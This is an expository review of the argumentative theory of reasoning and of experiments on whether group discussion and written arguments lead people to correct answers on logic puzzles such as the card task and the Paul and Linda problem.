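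Suppose two people disagree about whether it will rain tomorrow. If they have the same evidence, the speaker is as likely as the listener to have misjudged it, so she gains nothing on average by winning him over. If she has extra evidence and knows it, she should tell him what it is. If she has extra evidence without realizing it, a habit of arguing for her own view might help, but the same habit would make her argue just as hard when her evidence was worse than his. Dogramaci allows that an argument might reveal which of them knows more, but thinks this benefit is too small to explain such a widespread bias.

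After reading a draft, Mercier replied that it is best for both people to assume at first that they are right, and then let objective listeners sort the true beliefs from the false. Dogramaci still sees no reason why people who hold firm should find the truth more efficiently than people who give way more easily when someone disagrees.

*The Enigma of Reason* offers a fuller answer. Two engineers, Ella and Dick, have to design a bridge together, and both just want it to be good. Ella favours a suspension bridge and Dick a cantilever. Each could research the pros and cons of both designs. Or Ella could look only for points in favour of hers and against his, while Dick does the opposite, and they could then debate. If there are 20 points to find, each has to find only 10 if they debate, and judging the other 10 is easier than finding them.

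Dogramaci replies that designing a bridge is unusually hard. The reasons for and against most everyday choices are easy to find, and when people miss them, it is usually because of myside bias. Also, the engineers would save just as much work if Ella argued for the cantilever and Dick for the suspension bridge. The example shows why they should divide the work, but not why each should argue for the design they already favor, unless people find it easier to start from reasons they already have.

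His objection is weaker when people are arguing about what to do. Martin, for example, clearly gains a shorter commute by convincing Sarah. The objection is strongest when two people disagree about a fact that both would benefit from knowing. This is a problem for the theory, because those are the cases in which it matters most whether argument favours the truth.

A group may benefit from having biased members only if the bias is mild. In the computer models of *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, moderately biased individuals kept exploring theories that others would have dropped, and some of those theories turned out to be worthwhile. Strongly biased individuals ignored every theory but their own, and the community could split into opposing camps. *The Evolution of Reason Giving and Confirmation Bias*, however, argues that all three existing attempts to explain the bias as a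 useful feature of reasoning with others fail.

### Other explanations of the same bias

Michel and Peters (2020) argue in *Confirmation bias without rhyme or reason* that people also show a confirmation bias outside reasoning. A bias found throughout the mind would not be evidence that reasoning in particular evolved to persuade. Mercier and Sperber don't believe Michel and Peters' claim, but they have said that their hypotheses would be weaker if it were true.

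A bias towards existing beliefs in everything from perception to planning would also be a problem for the other half of the theory, because it would be surprising if people stopped being biased when they listened to an opponent.

In *What Is the Function of Confirmation Bias?*, Peters (2020) suggests instead that confirmation bias evolved because it helps people change others, and society, to match their beliefs about them. For example, a teacher convinced that a pupil is gifted may ignore the pupil's early failures and keep encouraging her until she does well. On this account, the belief becomes true because the teacher acted on it, and she need not have argued with anyone.

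The philosopher Andy Norman proposes a broader social function for reasoning. According to Carnegie Mellon University's report of his account, reason probably evolved to align people's mental states with the world and with each other. People who hunt together, for instance, need a shared outlook. Norman presents this as an expansion of the argumentative theory, but the two could make different predictions. A hunting party that must agree on a valley before setting out may do better to go together to the second-best one than to keep arguing about the best.

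Karolina Prochownik made a similar suggestion, that people might use reasons to recognize allies and build a group identity. Mercier and Sperber agree that people do this, but they think it probably did not shape reasoning itself, because people can also show their allegiance in other ways, such as wearing a badge or applauding a speech. This reply works less well against Norman, because he thinks people come to share an outlook by exchanging reasons.

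### Modules and upbringing

Several critics accept that reasoning is social but dispute Mercier and Sperber's account of the mind, which describes reason as a module, a specialized mechanism with its own task. Sterelny, in *Why reason?*, finds the evolutionary case persuasive apart from minor complaints, but is sceptical of the modules. Chater and Oaksford (2018), in *The enigma is not entirely dispelled*, agree that reasoning is a type of intuition and ask in what sense, if any, it is a module. In their reply, *Why a modular approach to reason?*, Mercier and Sperber say that the standard objections apply to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's peculiar version of the idea, not to the looser one biologists use.

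Whether reasoning is a module or a general ability makes little difference to how well people judge arguments, because either could be accurate or inaccurate. Chater and Oaksford also raise a more important question about how the rationality of an individual relates to the rationality that emerges when individuals interact, and they suggest that probability theory and game theory could help answer it. Mercier and Sperber mostly describe in words how biased speakers and fair listeners will arrive at good answers, whereas a formal model would have to state how biased the speakers and how fair the listeners need to be.

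In *The enduring enigma of reason*, Dutilh Novaes (2018) disputes the claims that the myside bias is an adaptation and that reason must have evolved by benefiting individuals rather than groups. The second point is relevant to Ella and Dick, because a habit that gives everyone a better bridge could spread more easily if groups with it did better than groups without it.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes accepts that reasoning has a social function, but suspects that people acquire it by interacting with others and not through genetic evolution. Sperber, in *Cecilia Heyes on the social tuning of reason*, replies that social learning and genetic evolution are compatible. He points out that humans largely learn about sexual intercourse from other people, and nobody concludes that sexual organs didn't evolve for it. Many evolved abilities can adjust to the surroundings in which someone grows up.

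Children who grow up where adults rarely give them reasons would be a good test. Mercier and Sperber cite research with Maya children which suggests that they can still tell some strong arguments from weak ones. They admit that in such experiments, a child who hears "the dog went this way because I saw him" may be responding only to the information that somebody saw the dog, not treating it as a reason.

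### Persuasion and truth

Santibáñez Yáñez asks how Mercier and Sperber's theory can combine its claims. They hold that reasoning evolved not only to persuade but also so that good reasons would change people's minds. But they also say that speakers make little effort, and in his reading audiences mostly accept arguments that are merely decent.

Mercier answers that only the speaker is trying to convince anyone. Listeners lose out when they reject valuable information, so their reasoning should come as close as possible to a fair assessment. The argument that reasoning leads to truth therefore depends entirely on the listener.

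Natural selection could nevertheless favour speakers whose arguments persuade equally well whether they are right or wrong. For example, a woman might get into 100 disagreements, be right in 50 of them and gain something each time she persuades the other person. If she argues carefully, she wins 30 of the 50 in which she is right and 10 of the 50 in which she is wrong. If she argues slickly, she wins 30 of each. Slick arguments bring her 60 wins instead of 40, so selection acting on speakers alone would favour them. But they remove the truth advantage, because *a* and *b* are now both 60 percent.

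Selection also acts on listeners, and should favour those who aren't fooled by slick but bad arguments. How well this protects them depends on how harmful their mistakes are and whether they notice the mistakes. Someone who believes a bad argument about where to find water will soon go thirsty, but someone who believes one about why the rains failed may never find out, and may lose nothing by being wrong if all his neighbours believe it too. So the evolutionary argument is at best a reason to expect good judgment about the kinds of claim that had consequences for our ancestors.

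Mercier is more optimistic about decisions. He argues that choosing what you can justify to others will often lead to a good choice, because other people are likely to approve of it and people are more often right than wrong. That may be true in everyday life, but in the bat-and-ball problem most people would approve of the wrong answer, 10 cents.

He also suggests that people who refuse to accept a good argument may have reasoned correctly about it, but other mechanisms kept them from changing their minds. For example, they may not have wanted to look like someone who is often wrong. This is plausible, but it protects the claim that people evaluate arguments fairly from much of the evidence against it. Even if he is right, debate may do little to improve people's judgments, because a juror can privately recognize that an argument is good and still vote the wrong way.

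Mercier and Sperber told the psychologist Ira Noveck that it would count against their hypotheses if people turned out to be deeply biased against reasons that challenge their views, if the myside bias were a by-product of something else, or if some other function explained the features of reasoning better.

### What depends on the evolutionary story

Much of this dispute has no bearing on whether truth has an advantage in a particular experiment. If *a* is much larger than *b* on the bat-and-ball problem, that result stands whether people evolved to argue, evolved to plan hunts or learned to judge arguments at school. Even if the evolutionary story were certainly true, *a* could still be smaller than *b* on a question that people are bad at thinking about.

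The story matters when nobody has measured the two rates. Researchers cannot test every question that juries, committees and voters discuss, so anyone who expects good arguments to win there needs a reason to think that the puzzles are typical. Mercier and Sperber offer one. If judging reasons is an evolved skill that people everywhere share and can apply to any topic, the puzzles are just a convenient place to observe it. If Heyes is right that people acquire the skill through practice, it may be much weaker among people who seldom have to defend their opinions. And if reasons mainly help people to agree, as one could conclude from Norman's account, a group might quickly agree on a wrong answer.

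By Mercier and Sperber's own account, reasoning should work best in conditions like those in which it evolved. They have in mind small groups whose members can answer each other, and Mercier also requires that the members disagree and share an incentive. A voter reading a leaflet cannot question whoever wrote it, and often knows nothing he could check its premises against. Even if reasoning evolved for arguing, we have to observe people in situations like the voter's to find out how well they reason there.

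## Why do groups solve logic problems that their members fail?

Most people fail the card task alone, but most small groups that discuss it succeed. David Moshman and Molly Geil showed this in 1998 by giving the task to some people individually and to others in groups of five or six. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) puts the success rate at about 9 percent for people working alone, and Trouche and colleagues put it at 70 to 80 percent for people in groups.

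Later experiments on the same task found smaller but still large gains. Massolo and colleagues report that in a 2007 study by Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu, 9 percent succeeded alone and 50 percent in groups. In a 2016 experiment in Japan, 20 percent succeeded alone and 63 percent in groups.

People can also learn the solution without a discussion. Maciejovsky and Budescu had some participants compete in auctions based on the card task, and these bidders learned as much as people in ordinary groups. But the bidders could see what they earned, which gave them a clue to whether they were right. Members of a discussion group have no such feedback and must judge whose answer is correct from what the others say. Discussion seems to help even when feedback is available. In *Teams Make You Smarter*, Maciejovsky, Sutter and colleagues (2010) found that teams of traders learned the solution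 faster than individual traders in a market version of the task.

People generally don't expect groups to do this well. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues (2015) asked Americans, Indians, Japanese, European managers, and psychologists who study reasoning to estimate how individuals and groups would do on the card task. Every sample underestimated how much better groups would do. People did so even after having the answer explained to them or solving the problem in a group themselves.

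### When one member is right

To find out why groups improve, researchers need to know what each member thought beforehand. They usually have people solve a problem alone, then in a group, then alone again. The last step shows whether people learned anything or merely went along with the others.

Trouche and colleagues gave the Paul and Linda problem to 98 students in a classroom at the University of Neuchâtel in Switzerland. The students first solved it alone, wrote down their reasons and rated how sure they were. They then formed 25 groups of three to five, and each group had to agree on an answer.

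The researchers analysed 22 of the groups, containing 87 students. Before the discussion, 19 students (22 percent) had the right answer and a valid reason for it. Afterwards, 55 (63 percent) belonged to groups that had settled on the right answer. Eleven groups had at least one member who started out right, and all 11 adopted that answer. In five of them, a single student persuaded the rest of the group, who had all agreed on the same wrong answer.

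The researchers left out three groups. Two contained a student who had answered yes without a proper reason. Only the third had a member who had found the right answer, but the group didn't adopt it. Its members argued that "married" and "not married" don't cover everyone, because a widower or someone in a civil union may not clearly be either. Excluding this group was reasonable, since its members had followed the logic and objected to a premise. If you count it, though, the right answer won in 11 groups out of 12.

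Trouche and colleagues then tested 151 French ten-year-olds on three arithmetic problems. Groups of four or five discussed two of the problems, and an experimenter explained the third.

- Three birds flying together take 30 minutes to circle a mountain. How long would a group of four take? The tempting answer is 40 minutes, but the correct answer is 30.
- Julie's favourite book is 33rd from the left on her shelf and 44th from the right. How many books does she have? The tempting answer is 77, but that counts the favourite book twice, so she has 76.
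- A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. How much has he made? The tempting answer is €10, but he has made €20.

In the table below, a solver is someone who had the right answer and a valid reason for it before the discussion.

| Problem | Right alone | Right after discussion | Groups with a solver that succeeded | Groups without a solver that succeeded |
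|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and Linda (students) | 22% | 63% | 11 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Birds (children) | 7% | 31% | 6 of 6 | 1 of 17 |
| Books (children) | 13% | 61% | 8 of 9 | 6 of 14 |
| Stamp (children) | 25% | 56% | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

On the birds and books problems, 14 of the 15 groups with a solver got the right answer. In 12 of those 14, only one child had the right answer at the start. The stamp problem had more solvers than either of the others, but they persuaded their groups less reliably.

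Claidière and colleagues wanted to know whether an answer could spread through a larger group, where no solver can talk to everyone. The participants were 226 first-year students at the University of Lyon, in 12 class groups of 11 to 25, with each group seated in a rectangle. They worked on the bat-and-ball and Paul and Linda problems, writing down an answer after 20 seconds and then every minute. After five answers, students in six of the groups began discussing the problem with their immediate neighbours, up to eight people each. In the other six groups, students could look at their neighbours' answers but not talk.

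On the bat-and-ball problem, each minute of discussion multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.5, compared with about 1.2 for each minute of silent looking. At the discussion rate, a group in which 20 percent are right would reach about 80 percent in three minutes. On the Paul and Linda problem, discussion again multiplied the odds by about 2.5 a minute, but they hardly changed in silence.

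The right answer spread through one group of 14 in which only two students had it at first, and through a group of 24 that started with three. Many students must have learned the answer from a neighbour and then convinced someone else. One discussion group that started with no correct answers also ended with none.

Students in the silent groups saw that others disagreed with them, but it helped them little, so groups don't succeed simply because people find their mistakes once they notice disagreement. The comparison doesn't show which part of a conversation matters, though, because students who talk hear how sure their neighbours sound as well as what their arguments are.

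The improvement isn't limited to Western students. *Robust Improvements on Reasoning Performance Following Discussion in Japan* (Boku, Yama and Mercier, 2018) found that every group with a solver agreed on the right answer, and that members kept their gains when they later worked alone. Some cross-cultural psychologists had suggested that people in East Asian cultures might benefit less from group discussion. *Evidence for benefits of argumentation in a Mayan indigenous population* (Castelain, Girotto and colleagues, 2016) found the same kind of improvement, and a truth advantage, among indigenous Maya in Guatemala.

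### Truth wins and majority rule

If truth wins, a group needs only one solver. Suppose a proportion *p* of people can solve a problem alone, and they form groups of *n* at random. A group has no solver only if all *n* members fail, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The proportion of groups that succeed is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For example, suppose 20 percent of people can solve a problem and they work in groups of five. How many groups succeed depends heavily on how many solvers a group needs:

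| What the group needs | Calculation | Groups that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One solver | 1 − 0.8^5 | 67% |
| Two solvers | 67%, minus the 41% of groups with exactly one | 26% |
| A majority (at least three) | 26%, minus the 20% with exactly two | 6% |

These people would do better to accept the answer of one member picked at random, who would be right 20 percent of the time, than to take a majority vote. A vote amplifies whatever most members already think, which in this case is wrong. If truth wins, the same five people are right more than three times as often together as alone.

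The Neuchâtel groups had about four members each, and 22 percent of the students could solve the problem alone. The formula predicts that 63 percent of such groups will succeed, and 14 of the 22 (64 percent) did.

The overall success rate matches the formula partly by luck. If solvers had been spread over the groups as expected, about 14 groups would have had one. Only 11 did, but three groups without a solver also succeeded, which made up the difference. So a matching success rate doesn't prove that a solver persuaded each successful group. Showing that requires checking the groups one by one, as Trouche and colleagues did.

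The formula greatly underestimates group success in Moshman and Geil's experiment. If 9 percent of people can solve the card task, then 38 percent of groups of five and 43 percent of groups of six should contain a solver, but 70 to 80 percent of the groups succeeded. Even if every solver convinced her group, about a third of the groups must have found the answer without a member who could have solved the task alone.

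This estimate depends on the 9 percent figure. Trouche and colleagues give the usual rate for individuals on the card task as 10 to 20 percent. At 20 percent, the formula predicts success for 67 percent of groups of five and 74 percent of groups of six, which leaves little or nothing to explain. Groups in which the researchers know that nobody started with the right answer would provide a safer test.

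### When nobody starts out right

In these experiments, quite a few groups solved problems that none of their members had solved alone. Three of the 11 such student groups found the answer to the Paul and Linda problem, and six of the 14 such children's groups worked out how many books Julie has. In Japan, Boku and colleagues found that most such groups succeeded, which they note differs from results in the West.

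Mercier and Sperber suggest that several people may each be partly right, and that the group keeps the correct parts. On the card task, one person might choose A, 4 and 7 because she sees that an odd card could break the rule. Another might choose only the A because he sees that the 4 can't break it. Both are wrong, but if each accepts the other's point, they end up with A and 7.

To see how much this could matter, suppose the task takes just these two insights, that 30 percent of people have each, and that having one makes a person no more likely to have the other. Then 9 percent have both and solve the task alone. In a group of five, the chance that at least one person has a particular insight is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 percent, so the chance that the group has both, perhaps in different people, is 83 percent of 83 percent, or 69 percent. For a group of six, it is 78 percent.

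That is very close to what Moshman and Geil observed. The 30 percent is only a guess that reproduces the 9 percent, and real groups surely lose some correct insights. But the calculation shows that a group can succeed far more often than the truth-wins formula predicts, even if no member is unusually clever.

A more mundane explanation is that one member may solve the problem during the discussion, as she might have done alone with more time. In a study by Claidière and colleagues, students got better at the bat-and-ball problem over the first few minutes, before anyone spoke to them. They got worse at the Paul and Linda problem over those minutes, though their first answers, given after 20 seconds, were probably close to guesses. Extra time may therefore explain some of the successes in groups where no member had solved the problem beforehand, probably more on some problems than on others.

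Records of what people say would help to separate these explanations. In *The effect of diversity on group decision-making*, Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024) analysed 500 dialogues from small online groups working on the card task, using three measures of cognitive diversity to study how differences between members affect a group's success. If groups combine partial insights, some kinds of diversity should help, because people who all have the same insight can't supply the one they lack.

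### Do people just follow the cleverest member?

A group might adopt a solver's answer without being persuaded by her argument. In 1999, Mike Oaksford and his colleagues raised the possibility that the other members accept her answer because they recognise her as the cleverest person in the group.

Mercier and Sperber reply that, in transcripts of the discussions, most people changed their minds only once someone had thoroughly convinced them that their first answer was wrong. Following the cleverest member wouldn't work very well on the card task anyway. The correlation between general intelligence and success on it is only 0.33, so the cleverest person in a group will often have the wrong answer. Mercier and Sperber also cite evidence that group members decide who is clever by listening to one another's arguments, whereas Oaksford's suggestion requires them to decide who is clever first.

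Transcripts are open to interpretation, however, because someone who has decided to defer may still ask for an explanation out of politeness. Claidière and colleagues tested deference more directly, by telling people what others had answered without giving any arguments. In an online experiment with the Paul and Linda problem, they told some people that 45 of 50 earlier participants had answered yes, which is correct. Nobody who had started with the usual wrong answer switched.

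The experimenters then acted as a stronger authority and told people that the correct answer was yes, without explaining why. Of those who had been wrong, 39 percent deferred and accepted it, but only seven of these 22 people could give a complete and correct argument for their new answer. When the experimenters added an argument, 78 percent accepted the answer, and 25 of those 40 people could justify it.

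A student in a discussion group has much less authority than the experimenter who set the problem, so it would be surprising if deference alone explained her almost perfect record. However, the online participants felt no pressure from people sitting across the table and might have deferred more readily in person.

### Do people just try harder in groups?

Oaksford and his colleagues also suggested that being in a group motivates people to think. Mercier and Sperber reply that groups usually fall short of what their members could achieve. This isn't decisive, because a group of hard-working people can still fall short if they coordinate badly. Their better reply is that if people failed the card task mainly because they weren't trying, paying them for a right answer should help, but even substantial payments generally don't improve reasoning.

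Claidière and colleagues' silent groups also count against the idea that company alone makes people think harder. Those students sat in the same room, had the same goal of reaching a consensus and showed their answers to their neighbours, but they did not improve faster on either problem once they could see one another's answers.

Mercier and Sperber accept that groups motivate people by giving them someone to convince and someone to contradict. The extra effort this produces is hard to separate from argument, because people exert it by arguing. It would explain why people look for better reasons in a group, but they must still recognise a better reason when they hear one.

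### Does the most confident member win?

Confidence is a more serious rival explanation, because there is good evidence that it sways groups even on problems with a demonstrable answer. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1997 study in which Paula Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek had pairs solve several kinds of problems, including easy mathematics. In 24 pairs, the more confident person had the right answer to a mathematics problem, and all 24 pairs adopted it. In another 12 pairs, the more confident person was wrong, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer. Confidence also predicted influence better on intellective tasks, which have a demonstrable answer, than on judgmental ones, which don't. This is the opposite of what you would expect if proof made confidence irrelevant.

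In 2013, Nicholas Aramovich and James Larson reached a similar conclusion with similar problems. People with the right answer tended to be more confident beforehand. But during the discussion, confidence affected which answer people preferred, whether or not that answer was correct.

Lucky guesses may explain part of this. Suppose 100 people take a multiple-choice test with four options. Ten understand the problem, 50 fall for the tempting wrong answer and 40 guess at random. About ten of the guessers will be right, so about half of the roughly 20 people with the right answer won't know why it is right. They will probably be unsure of themselves and have no argument to offer. If their groups ignore them, confidence will seem to have mattered more than being right, although nobody rejected a good argument.

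If both members of a pair were wrong, the pair can't show whether people abandon a right answer for a more confident partner's wrong one.

Trouche and colleagues avoided the first problem by counting people as right only if they gave a valid reason. They then looked for groups in which the most confident member did not have the right answer but somebody else did, because the two explanations predict different outcomes for those groups. Fifteen of the 16 such groups chose the right answer: all four groups of students, and 11 of the 12 groups of children working on the birds and books problems.

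Sixteen cases are not many, but the result is lopsided enough to be convincing for these problems. People with the right answer weren't much surer than the others, either. The students who were right about Paul and Linda rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average, and those who were wrong rated theirs at 63, a difference that was not statistically significant. In Claidière and colleagues' experiment, the most common confidence rating among people who were still wrong just before the discussion was 10 out of 10.

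The results were different for the stamp problem. In seven groups, a child had the right answer but wasn't the most confident member, and only four of those groups adopted it. In four groups, the children with the right answer were also less confident on average than those with another answer, and one of those groups adopted the right answer.

Trouche and colleagues think this happened because the solvers could show that their own answer was right but couldn't explain why the other was wrong. A child can add up what the collector received and subtract what he paid, which gives €20. But another child may say that the collector made €10 on the first sale, lost €10 by buying back for €80 what he had sold for €70, and then made €10 again. To answer the second child, the first has to explain that buying the stamp back isn't a loss, because the collector gets the stamp for his money. In an earlier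 experiment with undergraduates, changing the problem to involve two different objects instead of one cut the share who made this mistake from 46 to 12 percent. When both sides have an argument that sounds right, listeners may well go with whoever seems more confident.

### What people can do afterwards

If students had merely followed a confident classmate, they would have the right answer to one problem but wouldn't know how to solve the next. Trouche and colleagues therefore gave them two new problems to solve alone. In the first, the person on the second floor of a building has no dog and the person on the fourth floor has one. Does someone without a dog live just below someone with a dog? The answer is yes, whether or not the person on the third floor has a dog. In the second, a fish seller is looking at Marie, who is looking at a vegetable seller. Is a seller looking at a customer?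 That depends on whether Marie is a customer, so the correct answer is "cannot be determined", and a student who had only learned to say yes would get it wrong.

Thirty-four of the 87 students, or 39 percent, solved both new problems, compared with the 22 percent who had solved the Paul and Linda problem on their own. Among the 55 whose groups had reached the right answer, 31 solved both, but 19 of those 55 had understood the original problem before the discussion. Even if all 19 solved the new problems, 12 of the other 36 must have solved them too. So at least a third of the students who adopted the right answer in discussion seem to have learned the method, and the share could be considerably higher.

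The children learned about as much from each other as from an adult. After an experimenter had explained a problem to the class, 55 to 57 percent of the children solved a new version of it. Among children whose group had included someone with the right answer, 63 percent solved the new version of the birds problem, 56 percent the books problem and 44 percent the stamp problem. None of these figures differed significantly from the results after the adult's explanation.

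These results are hard to explain by confidence alone. But Trouche and colleagues deliberately chose problems on which arguments were most likely to prevail, so the results show that people can give arguments more weight than confidence, not that they usually do. The procedure may also have helped members who had solved the problem, because everyone had to write down a reason before the discussion and so had one ready.

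That could matter a great deal, because Aramovich and Larson found that people who are alone in having the right answer, and aren't very sure of it, often keep quiet. The other members then never hear the argument for that answer, so however good they are at judging reasons, the group does no better than it would have without the person who solved the problem.

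## Can a sound argument persuade on its own?

In a discussion, someone who has solved the problem can rephrase her argument, answer objections and sound confident. Trouche and colleagues tested how well an argument persuades without these advantages by giving people a single written argument from a stranger.

In their first experiment, 42 students in Paris worked through the three problems on Frederick's test and explained each answer aloud. After each problem, they read a printed sheet with an earlier participant's answer and explanation, and could then change their own answer. The researchers picked the sheet at random from four, two with the right answer and two with the tempting wrong one. The explanations contained no phrases like "it's obvious" or "I guess", and because they were printed, the students couldn't hear the speaker's tone of voice.

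Students who had the wrong answer switched in 18 of the 40 cases where they read an argument for the right one, while students who had the right answer never switched in the 35 cases where they read an argument for the wrong one.

Trouche and colleagues also gave an argument to the people who had tried the Paul and Linda problem online. Of the 166 who had given the usual wrong answer for the usual reason, 65 switched after reading the two-case proof, and 62 of those 65 could then give a valid reason for their new answer. None of the 19 solvers switched after reading an argument for "cannot be determined".

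Two follow-ups used the same problem. In one, every participant read an argument for each answer. In the other, the researchers randomly picked five arguments for each answer from those that participants in the online experiment had written, in case the arguments used before were unusually good or bad.

| What people read | Wrong people who switched (*a*) | Right people who switched (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
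| One argument, three problems (Paris) | 18 of 40 (45%) | 0 of 35 |
| One argument, Paul and Linda | 65 of 166 (39%) | 0 of 19 |
| Both arguments, Paul and Linda | 21 of 50 (42%) | 0 of 5 |
| One randomly picked argument, Paul and Linda | 41 of 83 (49%) | 0 of 20 |

The five randomly chosen arguments for the right answer each persuaded between 33 and 63 percent of their readers. The argument the researchers had chosen themselves persuaded 39 percent, fewer than four of the five random ones did, so their choice doesn't explain the result.

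### How close to zero is *b*?

For the Paul and Linda problem, *a* is fairly well established because it is based on about 300 people. *b* is much less certain because so few people solve the problem. If 15 percent of solvers were open to the wrong argument, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that nobody in a sample of 19 switched. Zero out of 19 is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 15 percent. Pooling the three Paul and Linda experiments gives 0 out of 44, which lowers the limit to about 7 percent. The Paris figure of 0 out of 35 is weaker evidence than 35 answers from different people would be, because only 23 people gave those answers.

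Even 15 percent is far below 39 percent, so truth clearly had an advantage here. But whether *b* is zero or 5 percent matters a good deal if people exchange arguments repeatedly.

The online figures also leave out the nine people who had answered yes without a valid reason. This makes sense for testing whether people who understand a proof can be talked out of it, but in ordinary life many people are right for bad reasons, and they may be easier to talk out of the right answer. Trouche and colleagues don't report how many of the nine switched. If all nine did, *b* would be 9 out of 28, or 32 percent, and most of the advantage would disappear.

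### Are the people who start out right just better reasoners?

The two rates come from different people. To calculate *b*, you need people who found a counterintuitive answer by themselves, and they probably reason better than average. *Individual differences in reasoning* (Stanovich and West, 2000) reported a correlation of 0.39 between university students' scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, and their performance on the card task.

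This could produce an apparent truth advantage among people who mostly can't tell a good argument from a bad one. Suppose 10 people in 100 reason carefully, solve the problem and accept only sound arguments. The other 90 get it wrong and accept 40 percent of the arguments they read, whether sound or not. A researcher who tested all 100 would find that *a* is 40 percent and *b* is zero, which is almost exactly what Trouche and colleagues found.

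One of their controls tests this possibility, although they designed it to check whether people were responding to the logic of the proof or just to its wording. They kept the story, in which Paul is married, Patrick is not, and Linda is between them, but now asked whether a married person is looking at another married person. The answer is yes if Linda is married, because Paul is looking at her, and no if she isn't. So "cannot be determined", the answer that comes to mind first, is now correct.

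Twenty-six people gave that answer. They then read the same two arguments as in the earlier follow-up, though the one for "yes" was no longer sound. Only one of the 26 switched, compared with 21 of 50 when the argument for "yes" was a valid proof.

These 26 people gave the intuitive answer, just as the 50 had, and it happened to be right, so they had not solved anything difficult. If they had accepted unsound arguments as readily as sound ones, about ten should have switched, and the chance of one or none switching would be less than 1 in 10,000. Ordinary people can therefore reject at least some bad arguments, and the selection of good reasoners can't be the whole explanation.

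But this bad argument was rather easy to reject. It proved that a married person is looking at an unmarried one, and the new question was about two married people, so anyone who compared the argument with the question could see that it didn't fit. The argument that the bat costs $1 and so the ball must cost 10 cents is much more tempting, and most ordinary people already accept it before the experiment begins.

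A related difficulty is that people who answer 5 cents have often thought of 10 cents first, as the crossed-out answers on Frederick's tests suggest. An argument for 10 cents then gives them something they have already considered and rejected, whereas people who answered 10 cents are usually seeing the argument for 5 cents for the first time. So *a* measures the effect of a new argument, while *b* measures the effect of an old one.

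A fairer test would take ordinary reasoners who had just been persuaded that the ball costs 5 cents and show them a tempting argument for 10 cents. Some might well change back. The follow-up with both arguments comes closest to this test. The 21 people who changed their answer in it saw both the proof and the argument for their old answer, and chose the proof.

### Why did most people not move?

In each of these experiments, more than half of the people who were wrong kept their answer after reading a sound argument. Those who kept it were not simply the most confident. Among the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer to the Paul and Linda problem, 42 percent of the more confident half switched, compared with 36 percent of the less confident half, a difference that was not statistically significant.

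People who had rated their own reason highly were more likely to abandon it (46 percent compared with 30 percent), the opposite of what we would expect if confidence made people stubborn. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the proof is so simple that some people saw the point before they could think of objections. It may also be that people who took the task seriously both rated their own reasons higher and read the argument more carefully.

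Carelessness could also explain some of the failures. Sirota, Juanchich and Holford argue that people who notice an error in their reasoning still decide whether correcting it is worth the effort. An online participant who half suspects that Linda's marital status doesn't matter may not bother to work through both cases.

A reader also can't ask what a sentence means. In the groups that Trouche and colleagues studied, a member who had solved the Paul and Linda problem always persuaded the rest, perhaps because she could try again when her first explanation failed. If each attempt persuaded 40 percent of those who were still unconvinced, five attempts would persuade 92 percent. That figure is probably too high, because people who resist the first attempt are likely to be harder to persuade.

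### Passing the argument on

Someone who has accepted a proof may not be able to repeat it. In the 1930s, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people memorize a written argument and pass it from one person to the next. Nearly all of its content was gone after a few retellings. If the proof about Linda stopped being convincing as quickly, it could persuade only people who got it from someone who had solved the problem.

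Claidière and colleagues tested this with 423 people online. The first 30 solved the Paul and Linda problem and wrote an argument for their answer. The researchers chose four complete proofs at random and used each to start a chain. People in the next generation solved the problem alone, read the proof from their chain, gave a final answer and wrote an argument for it. The researchers then picked a new proof from each chain to show the next generation, and continued until there were eight generations.

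The researchers only picked proofs by people who had started with the usual wrong answer, so every proof after the first came from someone who had changed their mind. The proofs remained just as persuasive as they were passed along. In each generation, roughly 40 percent of the people who had started out wrong switched to the right answer and wrote a complete proof of their own, and that share hardly changed from the beginning of the chains to the end.

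The people who were persuaded evidently weren't reciting the proof from memory. One of them read a proof two short lines long and wrote a full paragraph explaining both cases. In a second experiment, Claidière and colleagues showed some people arguments with most of the steps missing, such as "Not matter Linda's marital status this would be true". These arguments persuaded 26 of the 117 people who had started out wrong, while complete proofs persuaded 59 of 119. But 18 of those 26 (69 percent) then wrote a complete proof themselves, about the same share as among people who had read one (66 percent).

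A proof can survive careless retelling because someone who understands why Linda's marital status doesn't matter can work out the missing steps. Bartlett's participants, by contrast, had no way to recover a sentence they had forgotten. Still, a fragment persuaded only a small minority of its readers, and they were probably good at such problems.

The chains also depended on the researchers, who discarded every incomplete or mistaken retelling. In the second experiment, about a third of the people persuaded by a complete proof failed to write one themselves. If the researchers had passed on whatever a randomly chosen convert wrote, some chains would have included incomplete proofs or nonsense. A chain could have recovered from an incomplete proof, since most of the people persuaded by one reconstructed the full proof, but a wrong argument for the right answer would probably have ended the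 chain. The experiment therefore shows that converts who can state the proof do so as persuasively as the people they learned it from.

#### How far would it spread?

An argument can survive retelling and still not reach many people. Claidière and colleagues explored this with a computer model in which each generation consists of 1,000 new people. Ten percent solve the problem alone. The others each read one argument by a random member of the previous generation, and if it is a correct proof, they accept it and can repeat it with probability *T*. If *p* is the share of people who have the proof once that share has stopped changing, then

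*p* = 0.1 + 0.9 × *T* × *p*, so *p* = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9*T*)

With *T* at 50 percent, only 18 percent of people end up with the proof, and even with *T* at 90 percent, only 53 percent do. Many people read an argument by somebody who is wrong, and some who read the proof don't accept it.

Reading several arguments helps a great deal. If each person reads three, and one correct proof among them is enough, about half end up with the right answer even when *T* is only 50 percent. But in the model, wrong arguments never persuade anyone who is right. That assumption comes from experiments like those of Trouche and colleagues, and it would be unsafe on a question where the wrong arguments are better.

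### Majorities and authorities

People might also adopt a surprising answer because most others hold it or because an expert does. Claidière and colleagues tested both explanations with the Paul and Linda problem.

Hearing which answer most earlier participants had given persuaded nobody by itself. When people who had started out wrong also read an argument for each answer, 62 percent switched if the majority was right and 47 percent if it was wrong. This difference was not statistically significant, but it was based on only 61 people, so the majority's answer may well have had some effect on those who also read the arguments.

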